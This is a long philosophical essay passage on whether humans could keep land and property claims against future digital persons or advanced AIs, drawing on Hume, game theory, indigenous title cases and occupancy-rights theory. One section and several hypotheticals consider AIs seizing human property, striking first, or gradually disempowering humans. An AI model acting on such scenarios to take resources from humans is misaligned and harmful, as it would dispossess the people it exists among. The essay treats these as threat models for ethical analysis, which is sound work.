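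Krier (2009), in *Evolutionary Theory and the Origin of Property Rights*, thinks game theory can account for basic rights of possession but not for complex systems of property. Many humans in a digital economy might live on shares, pensions and rents from buildings they have never seen. Their claims would depend on complex property systems, so even a deep instinct to leave householders alone might not protect them.

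The game also has another stable convention, in which the intruder fights and the owner gives way. The payoffs are the same as before, so in the first example each player gets 2 when everyone follows the rule, and a hawk gets 1.5. The rule works badly for durable things like houses, because whoever takes one becomes its owner and has to leave when the next intruder arrives. It does exist in nature, though. In the 1970s, the biologist J. Wesley Burgess described a Mexican spider that darts into a neighbour's hiding place when it loses its own, and the neighbour leaves to find another. Nobody would say that the intruding spider has a moral right to the hole, so the stability of a convention of respecting owners does not show that owners have a moral right.

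### When the newcomer is stronger

The example assumed that both sides are equally likely to win. If digital intruders instead win 90% of their fights with human owners, then with the earlier prize of 4 and injury cost of 6, an intruder who attacks gets 3.6 − 0.6 = 3 on average, and one who respects the owner gets nothing. The human loses 5 on average by fighting and nothing by leaving. An intruder who expects to win more than 60% of the time does better to attack, even if every owner fights back.

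Digital persons might also have less to lose. If keeping a backup reduced a digital person's loss from an injury to only 1, she would gain on average by attacking even if she lost three fights out of four.

Hume saw that his theory had this consequence. In the *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he imagines rational creatures living among us that are far too weak in body and mind to resist us. He thinks we ought to treat them gently, out of humanity, but would owe them no justice, "nor could they possess any right or property". If digital persons became powerful enough, humans would be in the position of these creatures. Hume's theory explains why equals respect each other's property, but it gives a stronger party no reason beyond kindness to respect a prior human claim.

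Some philosophers would take this to refute Hume, since few people believe that we lose our rights by becoming weak. They seem right to me about justice, but their objection doesn't tell us what stronger latecomers would do.

### Would advanced AIs respect human property?

People who work on AI have been arguing about this, mostly without assuming that AIs would be conscious. In his 2026 interview, Guive Assadi said he was optimistic because every owner would fear being the next to lose its property. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue instead that humans and AIs may each have reason to strike first if AIs have no rights, whereas a long series of small trades would give each side something to lose by attacking.

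Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that states look after their citizens partly because states depend on their taxes and labour, and that this incentive will weaken as AIs replace human workers.

Much also depends on whether Daniel Filan was right that productive AIs could take from humans and still feel safe. Assadi expects the fear of becoming obsolete to stop them, but a rule against "the useless" is vague, and AIs could instead adopt a clear rule against biological beings, which would not apply to an obsolete AI. Humans have also taken from one group while everyone else felt secure. In 1942 the American government forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent out of their homes on the West Coast, and many of them lost farms and businesses for good. Other Americans went on buying and selling land as usual.

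Assadi can fairly answer that such lines tend to move. An AI that had seen its successors cheat the humans might wonder what they would do to older models. This worry would be strongest if new generations of AIs kept arriving and each owned a lot that it wanted to keep. It would be weak if the AIs were copies of one another, or could inspect each other's code and make promises they could not break, because they would not need human property law to trust each other.

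Whether AIs would respect human claims also depends on how much humans claim. If humans held a thousandth of all resources, AIs would gain almost nothing by taking it, and even a small risk of damaging their own property system might deter them, whereas if humans held half of everything, AIs could double their wealth by taking it. Assadi's argument therefore supports something like the home claim much better than a large, permanent share. For the same reason, humans who insist on a large share may be less likely to keep anything.

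Friedman, writing about space rather than AI, adds that people can hold property without a state if others know they will fight for it, even at a loss. His example is the Falklands War, which he says cost Britain more than the islands were worth but may have deterred attacks on its other possessions. But when he briefly considers intelligent aliens, he says the outcome would depend first on whether one side had overwhelming force. If humans were hopelessly weaker, their threat to fight would not deter anyone.

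Hume's convention also requires each side to respect the other's possessions, but the law currently does not let AIs own anything. Frank Fagan, in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, wants every untraceable AI to have an owner. He would usually give an AI on a firm's private server to the firm, and one loose on a public cloud to the first person to break its encryption and take control of it. If nobody had enough incentive to do so, the government would offer a bounty. He mentions that such an AI might go to court to defend its company against its maker, but calls the idea fanciful.

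Fagan's proposal may be sensible for the software he is writing about, which he assumes nobody can wrong. Applied to digital persons, it would let others acquire them by capture, as a hunter acquires a fox. A person whom anyone may capture has very little reason to respect her captors' property, so humans who hope to rely on the convention of first possession would have to start by letting digital persons own themselves.

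## Do indigenous peoples' rights rest on having been first?

Indigenous peoples are the best-known example of earlier occupants who lost their land to more powerful newcomers. Many of the governments that took the land now accept that taking it was wrong. Humans who expect to live beside a stronger digital population might therefore claim the same rights that the Māori or the Cree claim as earlier occupants. But the comparison supports human priority only if indigenous peoples have those rights because they were first, and most of the law and much of the philosophy base them on other grounds.

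### Two definitions and two principles

Waldron (2003), in *Indigeneity? First Peoples and Last Occupancy*, points out that "indigenous" can mean either the descendants of a land's first human inhabitants or the descendants of whoever lived there when European colonisers arrived. The two definitions cover the same people in Australia, but not in India. Under the first definition, India's indigenous people are the descendants of Stone Age inhabitants who lived there before the Indus civilisation, the Indo-Aryan invasions and the Mughal empire. Under the second, they are the descendants of the people living there in the 16th century, many of whom were themselves descended from earlier invaders.

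Some cases are odd under either definition. European whalers were the first people to reach New Zealand's sub-Antarctic islands, and Waldron thinks it would be silly to call them indigenous. Nordic countries recognise the Sámi as indigenous, although the Sámi's neighbours have also lived in the region for thousands of years.

The first definition corresponds to the principle of first occupancy, and the second to the principle of prior occupancy. Waldron argues that defenders of indigenous rights switch between them without addressing the difficulties of either.

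First occupancy seems to offer indigenous peoples more. If a title began peacefully and can pass on only by consent, then land that settlers seized in 1860 still belongs to the descendants of the people who lost it. But the principle applies only to land that those people had not themselves taken by force. The Polynesians who settled New Zealand arrived in separate groups, which later fought wars of conquest against each other. Waldron admits it is distasteful to bring up these wars when a country is trying to make amends, but he thinks anyone who relies on first occupancy has to, because the principle justifies a title by its peaceful beginning.

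He also thinks the principle is unsound even where no one took the land by force. It counts only violent dispossession as a wrong over land, but people can also do wrong by taking more than they need, or by refusing to share after circumstances have changed. This is why Locke added his proviso, and why a title that was valid at the start can come into question centuries later.

A claim based on prior occupancy does not require tracing how the occupants acquired their land. When the British annexed New Zealand in 1840, they found a working order with its own property rules and authorities. According to Waldron, they had to respect it "not on account of its antiquity, but on account of its existence". But by 2002 the farms and towns of modern New Zealand were also a settled order, and restoring the arrangements of 1839 would disturb it. So the argument against colonisation also counts against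 undoing what the colonisers built.

Waldron argues, then, that there is no good reason to look into the history of modern titles without also looking into the history of the titles they replaced. He does not conclude that New Zealand should leave everything as it is. He allows that a regime may be so unjust that nobody should respect it, however well established, and gives the example of slavery in the Chatham Islands, where invaders from the New Zealand mainland killed or enslaved the Moriori people in 1835. He also thinks that fairness between people alive today can require land reform. But he claims that being indigenous, in either sense, adds little to these reasons.

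### Where humans stand in the dilemma

If digital persons came into existence tomorrow, humans would be in the position of the Māori in 1839. They would want to keep what they have, and Waldron's dilemma is mainly a problem for people who want something back. So prior occupancy would serve humans rather well. Digital persons would have to respect the settled order they found, so they could not justify seizing Texas by pointing out that the United States had taken it from Mexico, or that Mexicans and Texans had taken it from the Comanche and others.

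However, prior occupancy would not stop digital persons from buying human land, because the settled order already lets owners sell. It would also protect humans less and less after a digital conquest. In the first few years they could demand their land back, but after a century or two of digital cities, their descendants would face the same argument Waldron puts to the Māori.

First occupancy would not decay in this way, which makes it tempting, but wars of conquest have left few people who could use it.

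### The water source that dries up

Waldron made a broader argument in a 1992 paper, which Christie quotes at length in *The supersession of Indigenous understandings of justice and morals*. He argued that an act may be unjust when someone commits it, but circumstances may change so much that the situation it produced becomes just. In such cases, he says the injustice "has been superseded". He adds that this does not always happen, since it depends on what has changed and which changes matter morally.

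His 2003 lecture illustrates the idea with two societies on a large plain, each with its own source of water. The northern society attacks the southern one and insists on using the southerners' water as well as its own. This is unjust. Later, the northern source dries up. Restoring the old arrangement would now leave the northerners with nothing to drink, so justice requires the two societies to share the southern source, which is the arrangement that the northerners imposed by violence.

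The example supports less than it may seem to. The northerners get a share of the water, and nothing suggests that they could have kept it all if they had driven the southerners away. Their claim also doesn't depend on the attack, since the drought would have given them the same claim if they had always been peaceful. They might still owe the southerners something for the years when they used the water without needing it.

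Supersession could help digital persons in much the same way. Suppose they seize half the output of a human power station while their own reactors are running well, and the reactors then fail beyond repair. On Waldron's view, they could probably keep as much power as they need to go on existing. The case is harder if the reactors never fail, and the digital persons instead make a billion copies of themselves who would stop running if the humans got their power back. Waldron's spring dried up by itself, but the digital persons created this need after the theft. If creating a need were enough to supersede a theft, anyone could keep stolen land by having enough children on it.

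The copies have stolen nothing, though, and letting them die would be a terrible way to punish the originals. It would be better to make the originals give up their own power first. Colonisation falls between the cases of the drought and the copies. Colonial governments encouraged settlers to come, but the settlers' great-grandchildren did not choose where to be born, and most have no other country to go to.

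As with Nozick's water hole, the drought would have limited the southerners' rights even if they had always owned their water peacefully. Having used the water first would therefore not determine who may drink it now.

### Replies to Waldron

Sanderson (2011), a legal scholar and member of the Opaskwayak Cree Nation, replies to Waldron in *Against Supersession*. He attributes to Waldron three arguments against returning land: that nobody can know what would have happened without the injustice, that entitlements fade with time, and that changed circumstances can make an unjust holding just. Sanderson thinks all three go wrong partly because Waldron describes the injustice as historic, when indigenous people still suffer it today. He accepts that circumstances have changed and that putting things right may require sacrifice.

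A thief who still has your bicycle on Friday is doing wrong on Friday, even if he took it on Monday. Waldron could answer that this assumes the bicycle is still yours, which is the point in dispute. In the water example, the southerners lose their exclusive right when the drought comes, so the northerners are no longer taking anything from them. But Sanderson's reply has force where nothing like the drought has happened. More than nine tenths of British Columbia is public land, and returning some of it would not leave anybody homeless. Whoever claims supersession should have to show what has changed and why it matters.

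Sanderson also denies that a people's relationship with a place fades just because other people now own plots there. Waldron himself conceded that lost lands may remain sacred a hundred years later, which supports Sanderson's point.

Waldron asked why defenders of indigenous rights borrow first occupancy from Locke and Grotius if they are unwilling to accept its difficulties. The political scientist Burke Hendrix answers that they are using the rules everyone else already uses. In practice, ordinary owners may refuse to sell, their titles do not weaken with age, and they may own far more than their neighbours. An indigenous people that claims land on these terms is asking for the same treatment. Hendrix does not think these rules are ideal, but he doubts they will change. He thinks egalitarians should generally support indigenous claims while the rules last, because somebody will benefit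 from the inequality and egalitarians have to decide who.

Humans could use this reply if digital persons came to hold vast estates under strict property rules and told humans that their old titles had lapsed, but it would not help humans while they hold the estates themselves. A landless digital person could say that humans enforce property rules strictly when the rules suit them, and that the same rules should protect whatever she acquires.

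Christie, an indigenous legal scholar, refuses to debate on Waldron's terms because he says he cannot productively engage with a literature that presumes one set of ideas about law and justice. That literature covers how people acquire property and which changes cancel a claim, but not how indigenous communities understand their relationship to land or what they would count as a morally relevant change. Christie thinks Canadian courts narrow the question in the same way. Settler judges wrote the whole test for Aboriginal title, claimants must meet it in long and very expensive trials, and governments may still infringe the title if they can justify it. By his count, only one piece of land in Canada was held under Aboriginal title in 2019.

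Waldron could say that people who disagree about justice still need some way to decide who gets the land. But Christie identifies a danger that humans would face even if digital persons sincerely tried to be fair. If digital persons ran the courts, a human community might have to prove its tie to a valley under a test devised by digital judges, who would also decide whether circumstances had changed enough to cancel the claim. Digital persons face that danger first, because humans currently write all the law.

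James Tully has argued that indigenous claims stand on their own terms. In a passage that Waldron quotes, he writes that they "do not derive from any universal principles", including the principle that peoples have jurisdiction over territory they have occupied since time immemorial. Waldron replies that the word "indigenous" cannot end the discussion, because people who make a claim on others have to give them reasons they can examine. This seems right, though Tully could accept it and say that the reasons lie in each people's particular history and dealings with a state. In that case humanity could not make the same kind of claim against digital persons, because it has had no dealings with them.

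### What courts and treaties rely on

In 1975 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on Western Sahara, which Spain had colonised from 1884 and was preparing to leave. The UN General Assembly had asked whether the territory was *terra nullius*, land belonging to nobody, when Spain arrived. The judges unanimously answered no, because the nomadic tribes were socially and politically organised and had chiefs who could represent them. The judges did not ask whether the tribes had been there first. Morocco also claimed the territory on the basis of immemorial possession, which is about as close as states usually come to claiming they were first. The court found that some tribes had owed allegiance to the Moroccan sultan, but did not think this should stop the people of the territory from deciding their own future.

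The High Court of Australia took a similar approach in *Mabo v Queensland (No 2)* (1992). It held that the Meriam people still had title to their land in the Murray Islands, which Queensland had annexed in 1879. In the leading judgment, Justice Brennan based the title on the laws and customs that the islanders already followed at annexation. He said that a people loses its title if it stops observing those customs, and that a government can extinguish the title by granting the land to someone else. Since the order of arrival cannot change, a title that ends when a people abandons its customs must depend on more than having arrived first.

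Canada's constitution has protected aboriginal rights since 1982. In *R v Van der Peet* (1996), the Supreme Court of Canada considered whether Dorothy Van der Peet, a Sto:lo woman, had a right to sell ten salmon. The majority explained aboriginal rights by the fact that aboriginal peoples were already living in communities on the land when Europeans came. The court required them to have been there before the Europeans, but not to have been the first people there. The activity also had to be integral to the group's distinctive culture. Van der Peet lost because the majority did not think selling fish met this test.

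The same constitution counts the Métis among the aboriginal peoples. They descend from both Europeans and First Nations, so they cannot have been in Canada before Europeans arrived. In 2003 the Supreme Court nevertheless upheld a Métis right to hunt for food, after looking at Métis practices just before Europeans took effective control of the area. A people can therefore have aboriginal rights in Canada without having been first, or even having existed when the colonisers landed.

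*Delgamuukw v British Columbia* (1997) concerned land itself. Newman's *Prior Occupation and Schismatic Principles* sets out Chief Justice Lamer's test. The group must have occupied the land before the Crown asserted sovereignty, which in British Columbia happened in 1846, and its occupation must have been exclusive at that time. If it offers its present occupation as evidence, it must show continuity between then and now. A group that drove its neighbours off the land in 1800 could apparently meet this test, while those neighbours could not. In Waldron's terms, the test is much closer to prior occupancy than to first occupancy.

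Aboriginal title also differs from ordinary ownership in ways that would interest people who want to keep territory closed. The community holds the land collectively and can surrender it only to the Crown, so no member can sell a plot to an outsider. The community also may not use the land in ways that are irreconcilable with its attachment to the land. For example, a group that claimed its land as a hunting ground could not strip-mine it. Humans who held farmland on these terms could not sell it to digital buyers, but they also might not be allowed to cover it with data centres and rent them out.

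Newman thinks the Canadian cases combine two ideas that do not fit together, a backward-looking respect for prior occupation and a forward-looking aim of reconciliation between aboriginal peoples and everyone else. He considers whether prior occupation might matter because it promotes economic efficiency, grounds a natural right of ownership, or protects people's identities, and argues that each explanation fits the cases badly or is unsound as a matter of justice. He proposes that prior occupation has been a proxy for something more important, a community's connections to its land.

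Judges still disagree about how much land a community can occupy. In *Tsilhqot'in Nation v British Columbia* (2014), the Supreme Court recognised title to more than 1,700 square kilometres for a semi-nomadic people who regularly hunted, fished and trapped there. The court did not require fields or houses. A trial judge later gave the Nuchatlaht, a First Nation on Nootka Island with fewer than 200 members when it sued, only 11.33 of the 201 square kilometres they claimed. He set the boundary mostly at 100 metres above sea level. Mondaq's *Third Time's The Charm* explains that the Court of Appeal rejected that boundary as arbitrary in April 2026 and granted the whole claim. It relied partly on inland trees that the Nuchatlaht had modified for cultural purposes. According to Ha-Shilth-Sa's *Nuchatlaht title case heads to Supreme Court of Canada* (2026), the Supreme Court agreed in October 2026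 to hear the province's appeal and will probably rule in the second half of 2027.

Even on the more generous view, occupation has to leave evidence, such as paths, traps or trees with missing bark. Humans could meet a test like this for a lot of countryside that Locke would have called waste, but not for most of the ocean floor.

International agreements also do not require a people to have been first. The International Labour Organisation's Convention 169 (1989) covers peoples who descend from those living in a country at the time of conquest, colonisation or the establishment of its present borders, and who keep some of their own institutions. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) does not define indigenous peoples. Its preamble refers to colonisation and dispossession. Its articles cover land that a people has traditionally owned, occupied or used, redress for land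 that others took without its free, prior and informed consent, and the enforcement of treaties.

The Declaration's demand for consent now conflicts with a rule of first possession. Until recently, anyone with a $25 permit could register a mineral claim online in British Columbia without the consent of the First Nation that lived there. Two nations challenged this under a provincial law that requires British Columbia to align its laws with the Declaration, and won a split decision in the Court of Appeal. Ha-Shilth-Sa's *Supreme Court of Canada to hear case that tests UNDRIP legislation* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court should hear the province's appeal in spring 2027. If the nations win, being first to register a claim will count for little against people who already live on the land. Humans living above a mineral deposit could make the same complaint against digital persons who register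 claims to it.

### When an old title meets later owners

The Cowichan had a village at Tl'uqtinus, on the south arm of the Fraser River, in what is now the city of Richmond. The Crown granted the land to other people, and much of it is now privately owned. In August 2025, Justice Barbara Young of the Supreme Court of British Columbia declared that the Cowichan hold Aboriginal title to about 300 hectares there, less than half of what they had claimed. The law firm Gowling WLG calls this the first Aboriginal title case decided in an urban setting where the claim included private land.

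Young held that the Crown's grants had unjustifiably infringed the Cowichan title, and that the titles held by the Crown and the city were defective. She called the Cowichan title a "senior interest", but she did not cancel private owners' titles, and the Cowichan had not asked her to. The province has to negotiate a way to reconcile those private titles with the Cowichan title. CFJC Today's *B.C. and Cowichan chiefs start negotiations after landmark court ruling on title* (2026) reports that talks had begun by March 2026, although both sides were also appealing.

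In December 2025 the New Brunswick Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that judges cannot declare Aboriginal title over privately owned land. In May 2026 the Supreme Court of Canada refused to hear an appeal. It gave no reasons, which the law firm BLG (2026) notes is its normal practice when it refuses an appeal. The court did not rule on private land, so the headline of CityNews' *Aboriginal title can't apply to private land, Supreme Court of Canada decides* (2026) is misleading.

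The Cowichan ruling was still under appeal in late 2026. The federal government is challenging four of the ruling's six findings, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*. British Columbia and Richmond are also appealing, as are the Musqueam, another First Nation, who regard the land as part of their own territory (The Canadian Press, 2025). In June 2026 a judge refused to reopen the trial for Montrose Properties, the largest private landowner in the area, which had known about the claim since at least 2016. Carpay, in *BC should repeal DRIPA and protect homeowners' property titles*, writes that the main arguments are set for November 2027 and that nobody has recorded a sale in the area since the ruling. He runs a legal advocacy group that opposes the decision, so his account of its effects should be read with some caution.

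Suppose a digital government seized a human valley in 2150 and sold it in plots to digital buyers, and the inhabitants' descendants sued in 2300. If the court followed Young, the descendants' title would rank above the buyers' titles, but the buyers would probably stay and the government would have to negotiate. If it followed New Brunswick, the buyers' titles would be safe and the descendants could expect at most compensation from the government. Under either approach, the result would depend on who lived in the valley in 2150. The descendants would not have to prove that their ancestors were the first people to live there, and proving it would help them little.

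### Which grounds humans would share

Courts and treaties most often rely on a people's presence when outsiders took control. Humans would have this basis for a claim if digital persons took control, but digital persons might have it too. If a digital community built a city on the seabed and a human state later annexed it, the digital persons would be the prior occupants. The Métis case suggests that this would hold even if humans had made them.

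Many indigenous claims also rest on dispossession. Digital persons have taken nothing from humans, so humans cannot yet make that argument against them. Many humans have lost their land, but to other humans. If the Nuchatlaht win their case against British Columbia, it would be strange for people in Vancouver to cite that victory as evidence that the Earth belongs to them. A collective human title could even harm indigenous peoples, because it would give everyone else a claim to the places those peoples are trying to recover.

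Broken treaties give a people a complaint that does not depend on who arrived first. In 1840 Māori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi, ceding sovereignty in return for guarantees that included protection of their property. Those guarantees bound the Crown because it had made them. Waldron suggests that New Zealand would do better to rely on the treaty than on a general theory of indigeneity. Humans and digital persons have no treaty, but they could make one. If digital persons promised to leave certain territories to humans and broke that promise, humans would have a strong complaint whether or not they had been first.

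A continuing political community can claim to govern itself. Humanity has no common government, but France and the Navajo Nation have governments, and each could claim to go on governing its own territory after a digital takeover. If *Mabo* is a guide, they would have to keep their institutions alive, which might be hard to do for several generations in a world that digital persons ran.

Humans are already attached to land, and they can appeal to that attachment without having suffered any injury. People have built their lives in particular places, and losing those places would harm them greatly. This might support a right to stay that does not depend on having been first. But the right would cover only the places people are attached to, and digital persons could become attached to places too.

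So by most of the grounds for indigenous rights, a future seizure of human land would be wrong, but those grounds do not give humans title to everything now. They may also fail to protect humans who lose their land without a seizure. Canadian judges can ask who occupied a valley in 1846 because the Crown asserted sovereignty there that year. If digital persons bought the valley one farm at a time, and gained the vote under laws that humans had passed, no single event would mark when outsiders took control. Humans could end up with very little land and no date from which to measure the loss.

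## Is there a right to stay in one's home that does not depend on being first?

It would be wrong to force out a child who grows up in a rented flat in Glasgow, even if her parents moved to the city only a year before she was born. Neither Locke's theory of labour nor first occupancy explains why, since she has worked no land and was not the first to live there. The political theorist Anna Stilz has an explanation that does not depend on who arrived first. It is probably the best support for the home claim, that humans may keep their homes and what they need to live.

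Stilz calls the child's right an occupancy right. People who have one may live permanently in an area and use it for their social, cultural and economic life. Others may not remove them or interfere with the area in ways that undermine these activities. In Public Ethics Radio's *Anna Stilz on Occupancy Rights* (2013), she distinguishes this right from the more familiar rights to own or govern a place. A homeowner in New Jersey may repaint her house or rent it out, and the state may make laws about what she does with it. But homeless people and children also have a right to live in the area without owning or governing it.

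The right rests on what Stilz calls located life plans, which are projects and relationships that are central to someone's life and depend on her being in a particular place. An office worker needs offices and an internet connection, a churchgoer needs her church, and most people need to live near their friends and relatives. Some plans are tied to a single spot, such as those of the Taos Pueblo people of New Mexico, who worship at Blue Lake and could not substitute another lake.

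Stilz told Morales-Gálvez (2021), in *Territoriality, Sovereignty and Secession*, that occupants must not have come by the place unjustly, but that the history of title to it can include injustice. A family that moved to Texas last year can have an occupancy right there despite the conquests in the state's past. A Syrian baker who settled in Gothenburg in 2016 can have as good a right to stay as a neighbour whose family has lived there since the 17th century.

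The right is also much narrower than ownership. It does not necessarily include a claim to the land's income or the oil beneath it, or the power to keep everyone else out. People cannot leave it to their heirs. An American descended from the Huguenots, the Protestants who fled France under Louis XIV, has no occupancy right in France if nothing in her life depends on living there. Children usually acquire a right where their parents live, but only because they build their own lives there.

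### A people's right to its place

The political philosopher Margaret Moore gives groups a larger role. She thinks individuals have a right to go on living where they live, and groups have a further right to occupy and control a place. In *A Political Theory of Territory* (2015), she counts a group as a people if its members think of themselves as a people, have a history of political cooperation, and can and want to run their own political institutions. Such a people usually has a strong interest in controlling the place it is attached to and in preserving that place's character.

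Moore thinks we often cannot say how far a person's home extends without knowing what community she belongs to. In the 1950s the Canadian government moved Inuit families from northern Quebec to the High Arctic, about 2,000 kilometres away. They were still in Canada, but they had lost the hunting grounds they knew and the relatives who stayed behind.

Suppose digital persons settle lawfully in a human town until they outnumber the humans a thousand to one. Nobody evicts anyone, and each human keeps her flat, her job and her friends. Stilz's occupancy right may then be intact, but on Moore's view the humans have still lost something important, because they no longer control the place.

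Stilz deals with this loss through a separate principle of self-determination. As she told Morales-Gálvez, a minority that has long been unable to identify with its state can claim to govern itself if it can run minimally just institutions over a continuous area. Only humans who lived close together could use this principle, because no government can settle property disputes or plan roads house by house for humans scattered among digital buildings.

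### When others have nowhere to go

Both theorists limit the right when other people lack what they need. Stilz thinks that refugees with nowhere else to go may be entitled to share a territory, but not to expel its inhabitants. If the two groups' ways of life clash, each has to give up enough for the other to keep at least the core of its own. *Climate Displacement and Territorial Justice* counts people as lacking a place if they cannot live somewhere with minimally just conditions, secure in their way of life and able to govern themselves together with others. It holds that everyone has a claim to such a place as an equal common possessor of the Earth.

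Angell (2019), in *Resource Rights*, counts Moore among the philosophers who think justice guarantees everyone a sufficient share of resources, though not necessarily an equal one. On this view, occupants have to make room until everyone else has enough.

A sufficiency limit would suit humans at first, because digital persons need so little. If ten thousand of them could run in one warehouse, a human valley could take them in with almost no loss to its residents. But a hundred billion, each needing one square metre for hardware and power supply, would cover an area about the size of Iceland. Stilz and Moore were not writing about newcomers who could double their numbers in a week, and neither says who should give way when the valley has too little room for the core of both ways of life.

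### The Algonquin claim

The Algonquins lived in the Ottawa River watershed, in what is now Ontario and Quebec, long before Europeans arrived, and never ceded the land by treaty. In 1983 the Algonquins of Pikwàkanagàn, a community on Golden Lake, petitioned the Crown to recognize their rights to the part in Ontario, about 36,000 square kilometres. They cited 23 earlier petitions, the oldest from 1791. Canada and Ontario did not agree to negotiate until the early 1990s.

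The petition states that the Algonquins have occupied the valley since time immemorial, which sounds like a claim to have been first. But the argument from occupancy requires only that their way of life depends on the valley and that they did not acquire it unjustly. Chaudière Falls, now in the middle of Canada's capital, is a sacred site for them, and so is Oiseau Rock, a cliff upriver with about 75 ancient paintings. They have hunted and fished throughout the watershed, and their traditions include duties to look after its plants and animals. All this would be true even if their ancestors had settled there peacefully in 1500, after another people had left.

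Moore thinks states are badly placed to reject claims of this kind. To explain why Canada may govern Ontario but not Vermont, we have to point to ties between Canadians and the land they live on. Showing that Canada governs well is not enough, since it might govern Vermont well too. The Algonquins have ties of the same kind, and often stronger ones. If such ties let states make laws, manage resources and decide who may settle, it is hard to see why they should not do the same for the Algonquins. A right that only prevented eviction would let newcomers surround a people and leave it with no say over its drinking water.

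The descendants of settlers now have lives in the valley too. In their 1983 petition, the Algonquins accepted this and said they did not want to dispossess others as others had dispossessed them. In the negotiations they sought to govern themselves on reserve land and to share control of forests, fish and game elsewhere. Their 2016 agreement in principle would give them 475 square kilometres, about 1.3% of the area they had claimed in Ontario, and limited rights to hunt and fish for their own use on other public land.

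The settlers' own claims may justify some of the difference, but bargaining power probably explains more. The Algonquins ran up $27.9 million in debt over 25 years of talks before the government forgave it in 2020. Humans and digital persons could also divide authority, with each governing some districts alone and both managing the rivers and power lines together. However, the Algonquins, as the weaker party, secured very little of the Ottawa valley despite having a good argument.

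### Which resources attachment can support

Someone with a right to stay in a place also needs food, water and space to survive, so everyone can claim a minimum of these. Stilz, Moore and others add that a person can have a claim to a particular thing that has become central to her life. For example, Muslim pilgrims pray at Mount Arafat as part of the hajj, and they can't substitute another mountain.

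Angell argues that anyone who accepts such claims must accept many more. He imagines an artist, Diego, who plans to paint the same diamond every week for the rest of his career. Frida also plans to paint a diamond every week, but any diamond will do. If the world has only one diamond, both need it equally. It would be arbitrary to give Diego's claim weight and Frida's none because she would have been content with a different stone. So people's plans can support claims to interchangeable things as well as irreplaceable ones, although other people's needs can outweigh either kind of claim.

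Norwegians, for example, depend on income from North Sea oil, and other oil of equal value would serve them just as well. On Angell's argument, they have some claim to an equivalent amount of Arctic oil as the ice melts, and so does anyone else whose plans require it. He reads Moore as denying this, because she thinks a group can make special claims only to resources in a region it already rightfully occupies. Angell allows that some people will see his conclusion as a reason to doubt the theories that lead to it.

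Suppose that a human town runs on power from a solar farm 500 kilometres away in an empty desert, and digital persons take over the farm. Nobody loses a home, but the town cannot carry on. Angell's argument explains why this is wrong, but it also implies that the digital persons could put it right by sending the same amount of power from a reactor. The townspeople's claim to electricity gives them no special claim to the desert.

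But a digital person whose life's work used a thousand times as much power as the town would also have a claim, and Angell leaves it to other principles to settle such conflicts. Nearly any ambition would create a claim, so those principles would have to settle almost every conflict.

### How far a human home extends

A person's right to stay covers more than her flat. If she works in one part of her city and visits her sister in another, she would lose most of what the right protects if she could never leave the flat. That doesn't mean the city has to stay as it is. She still has her home if her favourite café becomes a data centre, but she has a serious complaint if most of the clinics, schools and food shops close and she can't go on living there. The right would also mean little if rising rents could drive her out, so it presumably limits what landlords may charge or obliges someone to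 help her pay.

A rice farmer may depend on a river's yearly flood. Digital persons who dammed the river hundreds of kilometres upstream could end her farming without touching her land. Since occupancy includes a claim against interference that undermines people's practices, she has grounds to object to the dam. This does not mean she owns the upper valley, just as I can object to my neighbour's noise without owning his house.

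The same reasoning applies to the climate. Humans cannot survive for long once heat and humidity together stop sweat from cooling them, while computers can run at higher temperatures. Almost all the energy a computer uses ends up as heat. Humans now use roughly 20 terawatts of power. If digital persons generated sixty times as much from nuclear fusion, the heat would equal about 1% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs and would warm the planet about as strongly as all the carbon dioxide humans have added to the air since 1750.

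Any human whose life depends on a place, whether she owns a ranch or rents a room, could object to others making the planet too hot for human bodies. A habitable climate may be the most valuable thing that occupancy protects. But this claim limits only what others do to the climate, so digital persons would respect it if they kept their reactors in orbit and sent little of the heat to Earth.

Stilz's remarks on Kosovo suggest that humans would not have a right to occupy the whole Earth even if they regarded all of it as their home. Many Serbs feel deeply attached to Kosovo because of a battle fought there in 1389, and some think this entitles Serbia to reoccupy it. Stilz disagrees, because most Serbs live their lives in Serbia, and identifying with a place through a national story is different from having a life that depends on it. Likewise, the fact that our species evolved in Africa does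 not give someone in Ohio an occupancy right in the Rift Valley.

Nobody has an occupancy right to most of the ocean floor, the interior of Antarctica or the asteroids, because nobody has a life there that others could uproot. So the right does not support the claim that humans may keep a fixed share of all resources. Thinly settled land can still be occupied, however. Bedouin herders may not build anything, but they know the water holes of a particular stretch of desert and move around within it, so they have located lives as much as farmers do.

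People can also depend on places where nobody lives. Many Muslims begin Ramadan when someone sights the new crescent Moon, so they would have a complaint if digital persons covered the near side with black solar panels, but that complaint would not apply to a mine on the far side.

### Where a digital person lives

If a digital person could move to a server in another country in a minute and keep her memories, friends and work, forcing her to move would be more like making a human change telephone companies than like expelling a human from their country. She would still have an urgent claim to run somewhere, much as the landless people Stilz discusses badly need a decent place to live but may not need any particular one.

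Other digital persons would be much harder to move. One might run only on a type of chip that nobody makes any more. Another might have spent thirty years operating the cranes in a harbour, or teaching in a village school where all her friends are human. If the villagers voted to exclude digital persons and made the teacher leave, they would wrong her for the same reason that forcing the child out of Glasgow would be wrong.

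Fast thinking could also tie digital persons to places. A signal takes about 0.17 seconds to travel from London to Sydney and back through optical fibre. To someone who thinks a thousand times faster than a human, that would feel like nearly three minutes. She could converse normally only with people running nearby, so a community of fast minds might live in one city or even one building. Scattering them across continents would break up the community much as scattering a village would.

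Most digital persons would meet Stilz's condition of not having acquired their place unjustly. Someone who comes into existence on a company's server has done no more wrong by being there than a baby has by being born in a hospital. Her right would not make the server hers, but the company could not switch it off just because a better customer came along. If she could move without losing anything important, the company could presumably satisfy her claim by moving her.

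How much each side would lose by moving also seems relevant when humans and digital persons have to make concessions to each other. If a family would lose its farm and a digital person would lose a minute, the digital person should usually move. This rule would often favour humans, but it would also favour a digital person who operates a harbour's cranes over a human who wanted the harbour for a second home.

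A right to stay matters less to people who spend their lives moving around. A digital explorer might care more about being allowed to pass through many places than about being secure in one. This is also true of some humans, such as sailors, and a theory built around settled lives may give too little weight to the interests of both groups.

### Rewarding attachment

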